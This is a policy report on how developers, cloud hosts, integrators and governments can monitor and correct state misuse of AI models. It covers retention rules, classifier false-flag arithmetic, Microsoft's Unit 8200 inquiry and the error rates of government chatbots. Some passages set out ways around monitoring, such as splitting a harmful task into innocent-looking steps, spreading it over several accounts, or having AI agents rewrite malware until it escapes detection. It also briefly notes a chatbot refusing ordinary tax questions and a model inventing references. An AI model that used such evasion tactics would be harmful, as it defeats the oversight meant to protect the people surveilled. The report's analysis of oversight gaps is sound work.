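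If the reviewers suspect misuse, they usually contact the customer before cutting it off. Google Cloud staff may ask for an explanation, and the company can suspend a customer for severe or repeated abuse. AWS emails the address on the account and may suspend a customer who does not answer. In the labour ministry's case, that address belongs to the integrator, so the ministry might first hear of an investigation when the assistant stops working.

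### What secrecy takes away

Under zero data retention, no copy of a request is stored. Classifiers can still check each request as it passes, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company's real-time classifiers run on all traffic, including traffic under zero data retention. But nobody can reread a flagged request later or compare it with earlier ones.

That comparison matters because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request until one works. State espionage can also look harmless when each request is viewed alone. Since June 2026, Anthropic has therefore required data to be retained for 30 days for its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos series, with temporary exceptions for eligible customers.

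The rule does not cover older models. AWS keeps no requests or answers for Claude Opus 4.8, whatever settings the customer chooses. If GOV.UK Chat runs on such a model, the British government's own 12-month database is probably the only lasting record of what people asked.

Asking for local storage can leave a ministry less closely monitored. OpenAI stores data in Britain, Japan, South Korea or Australia only for customers approved for zero data retention or a similar arrangement, and both normally keep the customer's text out of OpenAI's abuse logs. OpenAI offers only storage in those countries, so the model may still process the text abroad. OpenAI can start keeping flagged text if it needs to investigate a severe risk, but it must first notify the customer in writing, which would warn a ministry under suspicion.

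Large customers may also get less human review. Google logs suspicious prompts to its ordinary models but exempts customers who have signed its Cloud Master Agreement. A government buying for thousands of officials seems more likely to have signed one than a small company that accepted the online terms. Google's rules for other developers' most advanced models are stricter and require 30 days of logs unless the developer approves an exemption.

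A model normally has to work on readable text, so encryption mainly protects stored copies of that text. If the customer holds the only keys, the developer's staff cannot open the logs, although automated software may still be able to analyse them.

Official secrecy mostly prevents human review. Only someone with the right clearance may read a flagged request that contains classified information, and a developer's ordinary reviewers will not have clearance from a foreign state. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that for such users, controlling who gets access may be more appropriate than detailed monitoring. In Strøm's terms, controlling access addresses adverse selection but not moral hazard, since a carefully vetted agency can still misuse the model later.

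An air-gapped deployment has no network connection to the vendor. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, customers download the software elsewhere and carry it in on a portable drive. Google has named three Singaporean government technology agencies among the early customers for its Gemini models on Distributed Cloud, but it did not specify whether each agency uses the air-gapped or the connected version.

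### Who sees what

The table combines the companies' documentation, as of November 2026, with inferences about the integrator and the state buyer. "Account" means a party can see which customer is using the model but not which official.

| Delivery | Party | Request text | Volume | End user's identity | Purpose | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's computers | Developer, as host | Usually stored for 30 days; only in passing under zero data retention | Yes | Account, or the official if each has one | As declared, or guessed from text | No |
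| Third party's cloud | Developer | Not on AWS or Azure; Google requires sharing for Claude Fable 5 | Totals at most | No | As declared | No |
| Third party's cloud | Cloud company | Automated checks; staff may read flagged text for some models | Yes | Account | Guessed from text | No |
| Cloud in buyer's country | Developer | As above; if OpenAI is the host, normally only in passing | Totals | Account at most | As declared | No |
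| Cloud in buyer's country | Cloud company | As for any cloud, sometimes with local reviewers | Yes | Account | Guessed from text | No |
| Air-gapped | Developer | No | Only if the buyer reports it | No | As declared before delivery | No |
| Air-gapped | Host: the buyer or its operator | Yes, if clearances allow | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only if the host is the buyer |
| Open-weight, buyer's machines | Developer | No | No | No | No | No |
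| Open-weight, buyer's machines | State buyer, as host | Yes, if it keeps logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it checks |
| Developer's computers or either cloud | Integrator | Yes, if its software keeps logs | Yes | Usually | Partly | Only through complaints |
| Air-gapped or buyer's machines | Integrator | Only with access on site | Only on site | Only on site | Partly | Only through complaints |
| All except open-weight on its own machines | State buyer | Yes, if it can get the logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it checks |

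The state buyer can learn the most in every arrangement, as long as somebody keeps the logs. On AWS, for example, the account holder can have full copies of requests and answers sent to its own storage, as CraftedSignal (2026) recommends in its security advice. For the labour ministry, the integrator would have to switch this logging on.

How much the developer can see when customers use its model through a cloud company can also change quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that AWS customers had to let Anthropic receive their Fable 5 requests and answers. By November, AWS reviewed the data itself and sent Anthropic nothing. Google tells its cloud customers to share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, but Anthropic writes that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements could be accurate if Anthropic's software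 analyses the logs there.

OpenAI's written security commitments for its country partnerships do not fill these gaps. In them, OpenAI promises to strictly control who can access its models and to review the risks before each deployment of a new model. They do not commit it to monitoring what a partner government does with a model afterwards.

### One true flag in 112

Even a party that can read everything has to find the misuse among ordinary requests. Suppose the labour ministry's caseworkers send 1,000,000 requests a month and 100 of them are misuse. A classifier catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests. All these figures are invented, but they show how the arithmetic works:

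- True flags: 90% of 100 = 90
- False flags: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999
- All flags: 90 + 9,999 = 10,089
- True flags as a share of all flags: 90 ÷ 10,089, or about one in 112

The classifier also misses ten cases. If each flag takes five minutes to review, the month's flags take about 840 hours, which is full-time work for more than five people. The reviewers would spend almost all of that time clearing innocent caseworkers.

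A better classifier would help a lot. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of legitimate requests, about one flag in 12 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 legitimate requests. The developer could also set the classifier to flag fewer requests, but it would then miss more misuse.

The developer mostly lacks the knowledge needed to sort the flags. Its reviewer can see that somebody asked whether a post suggests paid work. The integrator knows which part of the software the question came from. A supervisor at the ministry can check whether the caseworker was assigned that claim and whether the claimant agreed to such checks when he applied. The best person to sort the flags is therefore the supervisor, unless they ordered the checks.

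Grouping flags by person makes misuse much easier to spot. Suppose the ministry has 500 caseworkers who each send 2,000 requests a month, and two of them commit all the misuse, with 50 instances each. An honest caseworker gets about 20 false flags a month, while each of the two gets about 65 flags, so they stand out. A fraud investigator who asks about undeclared work all day might stand out too, but the ministry could immediately recognise that person as an investigator.

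This method needs stored records and a label for each user. Under zero data retention, the developer may have no such records. If the integrator sends every request through one account without labels, all 500 caseworkers look like a single customer.

### The warrant the developer never sees

A police officer uploads three months of a man's private messages and asks the model to list everyone he met, with dates and places. The same request, word for word, could come from an officer doing ordinary police work under a judge's warrant or from one stalking a former wife's new partner.

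The developer could require officers to enter a warrant number, but its reviewer has no access to the court's files and could not tell whether it was genuine. An officer could copy a real number from another case. A genuine warrant might also cover only one month of messages when the officer is searching three. The reviewer would also need to know whether the agency had a government exception.

Abuse can also leave almost no trace in the text. An agency that is rounding up dissidents might ask a model only to translate a list of addresses or remove duplicate names from a spreadsheet. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people can evade language-model classifiers by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts.

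Sometimes, though, the text of a request is enough to recognize misuse, as when a user asks a model to pick out critics of the government for questioning. Developers have caught state-linked users making requests of roughly this kind.

### The users developers have caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The most relevant cases involve state surveillance. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Chinese officials used Claude to judge how politically sensitive people's posts were and to choose targets for "control", which could include coercive questioning. In Mali, a single consultant working for the national security authorities used Claude to build a system that collected data from mobile phone operators and compiled dossiers on people. Iranian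 users built a browser extension that harvested the identities of people on social networks.

Anthropic also found a Russian espionage group that had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected the group's malware, the group's AI agents rewrote it until it escaped detection.

None of these users is known to have been a contracted government customer. The consultant in Mali worked for a government, but that government may not have bought Claude. The cases therefore show that a developer can catch state-linked users, but not whether it can catch a ministry that negotiated its own privacy terms.

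Anthropic caught some operations earlier than others. In June it banned an account building a commercial platform for spying on people in Iran and the Persian Gulf, before the platform was in use. But a Chinese religious affairs office was already using an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. All the surveillance cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, which Anthropic's 30-day rule does not cover. A ministry with zero data retention could use the same models and leave Anthropic no stored text to investigate.

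Outsiders can also misuse a ministry's account. In one criminal case, an attacker used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If a thief did this with a ministry's key, the developer would see what looked like the ministry's own traffic. The ministry and the developer would then both have good reason to compare records.

A developer might not be free to publicly name a contracted government that misuses its model, so a lack of public reports does not show that such misuse never happens. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 forbids either party to make public statements about their relationship without written permission. If OpenAI suspends a customer or ends the contract, it may share information about abusive content where the law requires it or where reasonably necessary to protect others. That might allow OpenAI to warn another government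 or the victims, but it does not clearly allow a public report that names the government customer.

When a developer catches and bans a user, it can also lose sight of the operation. After Anthropic banned the accounts, Mali's government deployed its surveillance platform locally with other models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that other users had also moved to open-source models when the company's safeguards hindered them.

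### Logs for an inspector

One remedy is to keep the logs in the buyer's country and give an independent inspector there the power to read them. Two new products supply part of the technology. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets customers store the logs in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends any alerts to the customer's staff, without Anthropic employees needing to read the text. The company planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026.

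OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, works similarly. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company receives only the category and severity of an alert, and the customer can investigate the alert in its own records. When appealing a restriction, the customer can choose to show OpenAI the text.

Both systems suit a bank that is worried about a dishonest employee or a stolen password, but they are less suitable when the customer itself is the suspect. If a minister has ordered illegal surveillance, the alerts go to a ministry security team that works for that minister. In the labour ministry's case, the alerts might not reach the ministry at all, because the customer is the integrator.

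The alerts may also miss misuse that the inspector needs to find. Anthropic's examples are signs of stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. A caseworker who snoops on claimants may not trigger an alert, so the inspector would need separate checks based on the country's own law.

To be useful, the inspector should receive the alerts and a complete copy of the logs directly, and the ministry should be unable to delete them. This is possible even without a connection to the developer, since Google advertises unalterable audit trails on its air-gapped systems. She could compare requests with warrants, consent forms and case files, which no foreign developer can do. She would need real independence from the minister and enough staff to handle the alerts. In the monarchy with the air base, she would probably have neither independence nor a law to enforce.

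### Cleared staff and monthly totals

A developer can also send its own engineers to work inside the government, as OpenAI has done at the Pentagon. They understand the model better than an inspector would and might recognise misuse that an inspector would miss. But a foreign state would decide who got a security clearance and could revoke it. Its secrecy laws would probably also forbid cleared engineers from telling the developer what they had seen. The engineers could object on the spot or refuse to help, but the developer might never learn enough to use its contractual right to suspend the service.

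The people who run an air-gapped system need not work for the model's developer. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lets customers choose Google or a trusted partner as operator and set requirements for the operators' citizenship and clearances. A defence ministry could insist on its own country's nationals. That would protect its secrets but give Google little independent information about misuse.

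Reports of totals are the easiest remedy for a secretive buyer to accept. The ministry would tell the developer how many requests it sent, how many the classifier flagged and in which categories, without sharing any of the text. OpenAI already has some of this information, because it collects usage statistics even under zero data retention. Microsoft relied on broadly similar business records when it investigated an Israeli military unit.

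Totals are good for detecting large changes in use. If the 500 caseworkers' monthly traffic rose from one million requests to ten million, mostly at night, the developer would clearly have reason to ask why. Totals are much worse for detecting misuse within normal traffic. In the invented example, if misuse rose tenfold, from 100 requests a month to 1,000, flags would rise only 8%, from 10,089 to 10,890, and a busy month could easily explain that increase.

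## What did Microsoft's inquiry into an Israeli military unit show?

Microsoft's inquiry into its work for the Israeli military is a rare public example of a company judging a foreign armed force from usage totals and other business records. Microsoft was the host, Israel's defence ministry was the state buyer, and the affected people were Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The case mostly concerns cloud storage. Microsoft also withdrew some AI services but has not said whether they included a frontier model, so it is better evidence about hosts than about developers.

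### The first review

In early 2025, reporters obtained leaked records of the Israeli military's dealings with Microsoft. Abraham wrote in *Leaked documents show ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* that dozens of army units had bought services on Microsoft's Azure cloud and that the military relied heavily on AI from Microsoft and its partner OpenAI. A separate Associated Press investigation, summarised in Fortune, found that the military's use of commercial AI products grew nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

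Microsoft (2025) responded in May, confirming that it sold the ministry software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including language translation. Microsoft and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the terms of service. Ynetnews' *Microsoft aided Israel's hostage rescue, denies tech used to harm civilians* noted that Microsoft did not name the outside firm or directly address claims that OpenAI's technology had helped to transcribe and translate intercepted communications.

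Microsoft admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on government clouds supplied by other companies. Its review therefore could not clear the ministry in general. But those gaps don't explain what Microsoft missed, because the data that reporters wrote about three months later was stored on Azure itself.

### 11,500 terabytes in the Netherlands

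On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published a joint investigation into Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. The unit's commander met Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure. Unit 8200 then used this area to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls, because its own servers had room only for the calls of tens of thousands of suspects.

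Some of these claims have better support than others. The leaked documents suggested that 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, enough for about 200 million hours of audio, were on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands by July 2025. They did not show how much of that data belonged to Unit 8200. The most serious claim, that the unit used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, came from three unnamed intelligence sources. Several sources also said the archive had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks.

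Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. It said Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. The Israeli military first said its agreements with companies were legally supervised. After publication, it denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it "on the storage or processing of data". That denial is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft reported the following month.

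In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that European laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Microsoft eventually acted under its own terms of service, without a court order.

### Looking for misuse without opening the files

On 15 August, Microsoft announced a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run it, with help from a technical consultancy. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave employees the first results on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He wrote that the company had found evidence for "elements" of The Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled specified subscriptions for both storage and AI.

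The reviewers worked from Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and never opened the ministry's files. A storage bill can show how much data a ministry keeps in one country, but not whether the files are phone calls or whose voices are on them. Emails could show this if employees had written down what the customer told them. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had heard that the unit was running out of space for audio files, and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out".

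Microsoft's public finding is narrower than many accounts of it. The company has not said which parts of the reporting it could not support, and it has not claimed to have established what was in the files. Yet a 2026 shareholder proposal, published by the Catholic social justice group IPJC, states that Microsoft "confirmed" the storage of mass surveillance data. Microsoft may have been blunter in private. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, cited sources who said the company told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated its terms.

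Smith acknowledged that some of the reporters' sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". There are good reasons for such commitments. Other governments would hesitate to use a host that opened a ministry's files whenever a newspaper made an allegation, and in this case the reviewers might have ended up listening to the intercepted calls themselves. But the commitments protect the customer's privacy. The Palestinians whose calls the unit reportedly stored had no contract with Microsoft, and the commitments made it harder to find out whether anyone had violated their privacy.

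Microsoft partly got around this by giving the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. This put the burden of proof on the ministry, which could read the files, and seems sensible for any host that cannot or will not read its customers' files. Microsoft has not published the ministry's answer.

Thousands of terabytes in a foreign data centre are easy to notice on a bill, but misuse of a frontier model can easily go unnoticed in a customer's monthly totals. The reporters also had leaked documents and sources inside both organisations, during a war that was in the news every day. Most customers attract far less attention from journalists. If no similar misuse by another government has been found, a lack of such good sources may be the reason.

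### Where the data went, and what stayed

Unit 8200 had apparently moved the archive before Microsoft disabled the services. Davies and Abraham reported that the data seemed to have left the Netherlands within days of the August article, about six weeks before Smith's announcement. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* put the amount at up to 8,000 terabytes. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented, and Microsoft has said only that public reports mentioned a competing cloud. Amazon's Project Nimbus contract reportedly bars it from suspending services as Microsoft did.

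If the reports are right, Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance without stopping it. An unnamed Israeli security official said the decision would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025). An official would probably say that anyway, but it fits the timing. In the Israeli press, however, Bet Levi's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) said the move raised questions about the military's dependence on American technology companies.

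Microsoft kept most of its business with the ministry. The ministry retained its other software, cloud and AI services, including translation, and Microsoft continued to help defend Israel against cyberattacks. The military also had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. When the Associated Press asked how Microsoft would stop the military from moving the same work to one of them, the company would not answer. This is a serious gap, because switching off one subscription does little if the customer can continue under another.

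Microsoft may still lose business. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reported that the ministry wanted to renew its contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026, and that defence units had already moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. The suspension was probably not the only reason, since Microsoft had also lost the Nimbus tender to those two companies.

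### The June 2026 statement

Microsoft closed the case on 4 June 2026 with a five-page statement, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Covington had finished its work and its factual findings "remain the same". Microsoft did not publish the law firm's report. It announced five changes:

- stronger checks before it signs contracts related to national security;
- a review of how it oversees employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States;
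- periodic reviews of its acceptable-use and national security policies, and of how they apply when a project or the political situation changes;
- more guidance for employees on what the policies mean in practice and when to raise a question;
- more ways for employees to report concerns, including an anonymous channel called Trusted Technology Review.

Microsoft had already announced the reporting channel and the work on pre-contract checks in November 2025, in its *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025). The statement sets almost no deadlines.

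The changes are meant to help Microsoft learn more before signing a contract and hear more from its own staff. That is a reasonable place to start if, as the reporters' sources claimed, people in the Israeli subsidiary knew roughly what the unit was doing. None of the changes lets Microsoft see more of what a customer stores.

The review of security clearances may therefore matter most, since secrecy laws can stop cleared employees from telling headquarters what they know. Microsoft does not give this as its reason for the review, but other reports suggest a similar concern. Ynetnews' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* cited people familiar with the inquiry who said it had examined whether staff in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the military. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were still reservists in it.

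Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in 2026. According to The Decoder's summary of the Globes reporting, Microsoft had investigated whether the subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used its systems. Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) stated that Haimovich left because of the inquiry, but Microsoft's June statement does not mention him. If Globes is right, some of this information never reached headquarters. A developer that sells to foreign governments through local offices could have the same problem.

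### Staff, rights groups and shareholders

Employees began protesting against the Israeli contracts well before the second review. Hossam Nasr, an organiser with No Azure for Apartheid whom Microsoft had fired, called the September decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but objected that it affected only a few services and one unit. In August 2026 organisers were still demanding that Microsoft cut its ties with the Israeli military (KIRO 7, *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026).

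Rights groups took a similar view. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) called the suspension "an important first step". Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Access Now and others asked Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities and suspend any service that contributed to abuses. In May 2026 several groups, including the digital rights organisation EFF, asked Microsoft to publish its findings. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission about Microsoft's processing of Palestinians' data, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*.

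Some shareholders wanted Microsoft to report on how well its human rights checks detect and prevent misuse by customers. The board opposed the proposal, saying the company already had a robust programme in line with international standards, as The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (2025) reported. JLens, a Jewish investor network, and the Anti-Defamation League also opposed it, and JLens argued that it was discriminatory and aimed at Israel. Of the two big firms that advise shareholders on voting, Glass Lewis recommended a vote against and Institutional Shareholder Services a vote in favour, according to a JLens timeline carried by Business Wire. The proposal failed in December 2025 with 26.34% of the vote (official results, Microsoft, 2025).

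The investors filed their shareholder proposal again in 2026. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) put the filers' combined holdings at more than $300 million, up from $80 million a year earlier, though this is still a tiny fraction of Microsoft's value. Shareholders were due to vote on 8 December 2026.

The investors' best argument, in Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Why Investors Re-Filed the HRDD Shareholder Proposal, Despite Microsoft's Summary-of-Findings Report* (2026), is that journalists found the misuse and Microsoft's own checks did not. Smith had more or less conceded this when he thanked The Guardian. Their claim that the June statement gives no insight into the inquiry's methods is less fair, since the statement explains that the reviewers used business data and did not examine the ministry's content. The investors also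 worry that firing protesters will discourage other employees from reporting abuses. Microsoft promises not to retaliate against anyone who uses the new channel, but its reforms depend heavily on staff believing this promise.

On 7 December 2026, the day before the vote, a coalition of legal groups again demanded the full factual findings, as Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) announced. The same day, two other groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits to work, travel for medical care or visit family. According to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli 'apartheid' via military permit app*, the two groups relied on internal Microsoft records from a whistleblower and said these showed that servers in the Netherlands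 handled some of the app's security and login functions.

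## Who can correct the model when it gives wrong or harmful answers?

Switching off a subscription, as Microsoft did, can end a company's part in misuse, but it does not correct a model's wrong answers. Even if everyone follows the usage policy, a model can give false advice, treat some groups worse than others, work badly in the local language or behave differently after an update. Who can fix these problems depends on which part of the system caused them.

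### What shapes an answer

Five things shape the answer that a caseworker in the invented labour ministry reads, and no single party controls them all:

- The trained parameters are the numbers that training produces. The model's general knowledge, language skills and habits depend on them, and usually only the developer can change them.
- Filters block some questions and answers. The developer and the host may run their own, and the integrator can add more.
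- The system prompt comes from the integrator.
- The supplied documents are the ministry's guidance. The ministry writes the pages, but the integrator decides which ones to index and which to prefer when several match a question.
- The working procedure is up to the ministry. It could, for example, require caseworkers to open the linked guidance before they refuse a claim.

A government that buys a model can do a lot to correct its answers without changing its parameters. For example, the Government Digital Service improved GOV.UK Chat partly by giving more weight to current and authoritative types of page, instead of selecting text only by how closely its meaning matched the question.

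Filters are more limited, because they can block a wrong answer but can't supply the right one. When a reporter for the consumer group Which? asked GOV.UK Chat how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate, it repeatedly refused to answer, even after she rephrased the question. This was partly by design, since the chatbot is not supposed to give advice.

Bias and weak language skills mostly come from the model's parameters, so a ministry can look for these problems but depends on the developer to fix them. To check for bias, the labour ministry could send pairs of questions that differ only in the claimant's nationality and compare the answers. If the answers differed where nationality is legally irrelevant, the integrator could have its software delete nationality from those questions, which would protect this ministry's claimants but leave the model itself unchanged.

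A government may decide not to offer translation. According to Which?, GOV.UK Chat does not translate its answers because the government cannot yet guarantee accurate translations. A ministry whose public speaks little English has to provide answers in a language people understand.

### Where a government ranks

Developers train their models to give some parties' instructions priority over others'. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) ranks Anthropic first, then operators, then users. An operator is a company or person that accesses Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, usually to build a product. Operators normally give their instructions in the system prompt. Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted employer, and a user as a fairly trusted adult member of the public.

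A party's rank depends on its role in the conversation, so a government has no special rank. The British government writes the system prompt for GOV.UK Chat, so it is an operator. In the labour ministry's service, the integrator is the operator and the caseworker is the user, so the ministry has no rank. Claude receives the ministry's guidance as documents, and Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions in documents as information, not as commands. If the guidance bars staff from refusing a claim without a second check, Claude may report that rule but is not supposed to take it as a command. To give Claude a command, the ministry has to persuade the integrator to put it in the system prompt.

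OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar "chain of command", from OpenAI to developers to users. A "developer" here is the customer who builds on OpenAI's model, which in the labour ministry's case would be the integrator. Developers and users can change defaults such as tone, but not the hard rules, which mostly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm and breaking the law. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model should follow their other instructions, except those in categories that require a refusal or a safer answer.

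The ranking can restrain a state buyer. If a ministry running its own assistant told Claude not to discuss a reform still before parliament, Claude should comply, because the ministry plausibly has a legitimate reason. But Claude should refuse an instruction to tell claimants that they have no right of appeal when they do. Anthropic wants Claude to give operators less benefit of the doubt the more harmful their instructions could be. This protects claimants, although a foreign company designed the protection and can revise it.

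A system prompt also works only as well as the model has been trained to follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow its specification, partly because no training process can cover every situation. If a model doesn't follow a legitimate system prompt, the integrator can reword the prompt but can't retrain the model.

### From a complaint to a repair

Suppose the claimant with two part-time jobs reads about the new earnings limit in a newspaper and appeals. The ministry pays her. An appeals officer then notices the same mistake in three other files and asks the integrator for its logs.

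The log contains the question, the passages the software found, the system prompt and the model version. An engineer runs the question again with the current page in place of the old one. If the answer is now correct, the old page was the cause. If it is still wrong, she changes other things one at a time. She repeats each test several times because a model can give different answers to the same question.

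| What the engineer finds | Who must act |
|---|---|
| The index held an old page | The integrator refreshes the index; the ministry insists on a better schedule |
| The ministry's current page is wrong | The ministry rewrites it |
| The right page was in the index, but the search missed it | The integrator changes the search |
| The model had the right page but left out a condition, and a clearer system prompt fixes this | The integrator rewrites the prompt |
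| No wording fixes it, but another model answers correctly | The developer retrains the model, or the integrator switches to the other one |
| A filter removed a necessary warning | Whoever runs the filter: the integrator, the host or the developer |
| The answer was right and the caseworker misread it | The ministry changes its training or procedure |

In this case the index held an old page, which the integrator can replace in an afternoon. Finding everyone else who was affected takes longer. The integrator can search the log for every answer based on that page, but the questions contain no names, so the ministry must match the times and caseworkers to its own files and reopen the refusals. The developer is not involved and probably never hears about it.

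If the fault lay in the model's parameters, Anthropic's standard terms would not require it to correct a particular wrong answer, because they supply the model "as is". Switching to another model would usually be faster for the ministry than waiting for a better version, if the integrator had built its software to allow that.

Even a government that controls most of the system may not fix the particular answer somebody complains about. The Government Digital Service rules out special fixes for single questions because its chatbot covers so many pages, and every change has to work across all of them. That is sensible engineering, but a person who reports an error may wait a long time for that answer to change. The labour ministry covers far fewer rules, so it could add a few special instructions.

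### How often government assistants are wrong

Britain has evaluated GOV.UK Chat in unusual detail. The Government Digital Service scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand in the web pilot, and later reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope in the app pilot. The chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If its reported accuracy of 90% applies to the answers it gives, about 79 of every 100 such questions get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. Many of the inaccurate answers dealt with only part of the question.

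The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that people asked more than 15,000 questions in the seven weeks before the official launch on 14 May 2026, and that performance stayed at the pilot's level. At that level, up to about 1,300 answers would have been inaccurate, or fewer if many of the questions were out of scope.

Outsiders have found some of these errors. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), an article by a British group that campaigns on tax for people with low incomes, describes a test in May 2026. The chatbot said that no capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, although it can be. It also told someone with a pension of £33,000 that they did not have to repay their winter heating payment. This depends on total income, and any other income could push them over the £35,000 threshold. The results suggested an accuracy below 90%,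 though the sample was small and covered only tax.

The heating answer did go on to mention the threshold and link to the guidance. Public Sector Network discusses another answer that left out a threshold, and argues that this kind of omission is harder to deal with than an obvious invention. A caseworker who knows the subject would probably catch an invented benefit, but a true general rule with a missing exception looks fine.

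According to Which?, someone who relies on a wrong answer still owes the tax and may have to pay a penalty. Bad official advice can bind the tax authority only if the taxpayer reasonably relied on it and collecting the tax anyway would be unfair enough to be an abuse of power. The official guidance, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), calls the chatbot experimental and tells people to double-check its answers. These warnings are honest, but they make it harder for a misled taxpayer to argue that relying on the chatbot was reasonable.

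Wrong answers can do much more harm in Britain's asylum system. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, describes two tools that the Home Office, the interior ministry, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o in Microsoft's cloud. One summarises asylum interviews for the caseworkers who decide claims, and the other searches policy information about applicants' home countries. In the pilot of the first tool, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, and the Home Office removed them. It still gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers from April 2026.

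Results from later checks look worse. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of the 203 summaries the Home Office checked failed (22%). If the sample was random, the true rate is probably between 17% and 28%. The tool has not necessarily become less accurate, because the pilot may have used a different standard and the marking form is not public. But Open Rights Group found that experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, so these checks would have missed most of the failures.

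Open Rights Group campaigns to ban AI from immigration decisions and uses strong language, but its evidence comes from ministers' letters, parliamentary answers and freedom of information requests. Most worryingly, applicants can correct the record of their interview but cannot see the summary, so the people most likely to notice a missing fact have no chance to do so.

### Who paid for Deloitte's footnotes

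A government can also receive a model's errors without buying the model. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the department's system for penalising job seekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte's report, published in July 2025, contained three academic references that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). The corrected version removed more than a dozen false references and footnotes.

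Neither Deloitte's checks nor those of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations caught the errors before publication. Fortune (2025) reported that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed them and alerted the media. After a journalist's enquiry, a deputy secretary at the department demanded an explanation from Deloitte by the end of the day. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model on Microsoft's Azure. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

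CFO Dive reported that Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, or about 22%. Australian taxpayers paid the rest. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft is known to have paid anything. That seems right, because language models are well known to invent references and Deloitte could have looked each one up. The department could have protected itself with a contract clause requiring Deloitte to disclose its use of AI before delivering the report.

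### Grok's failures and its government customers

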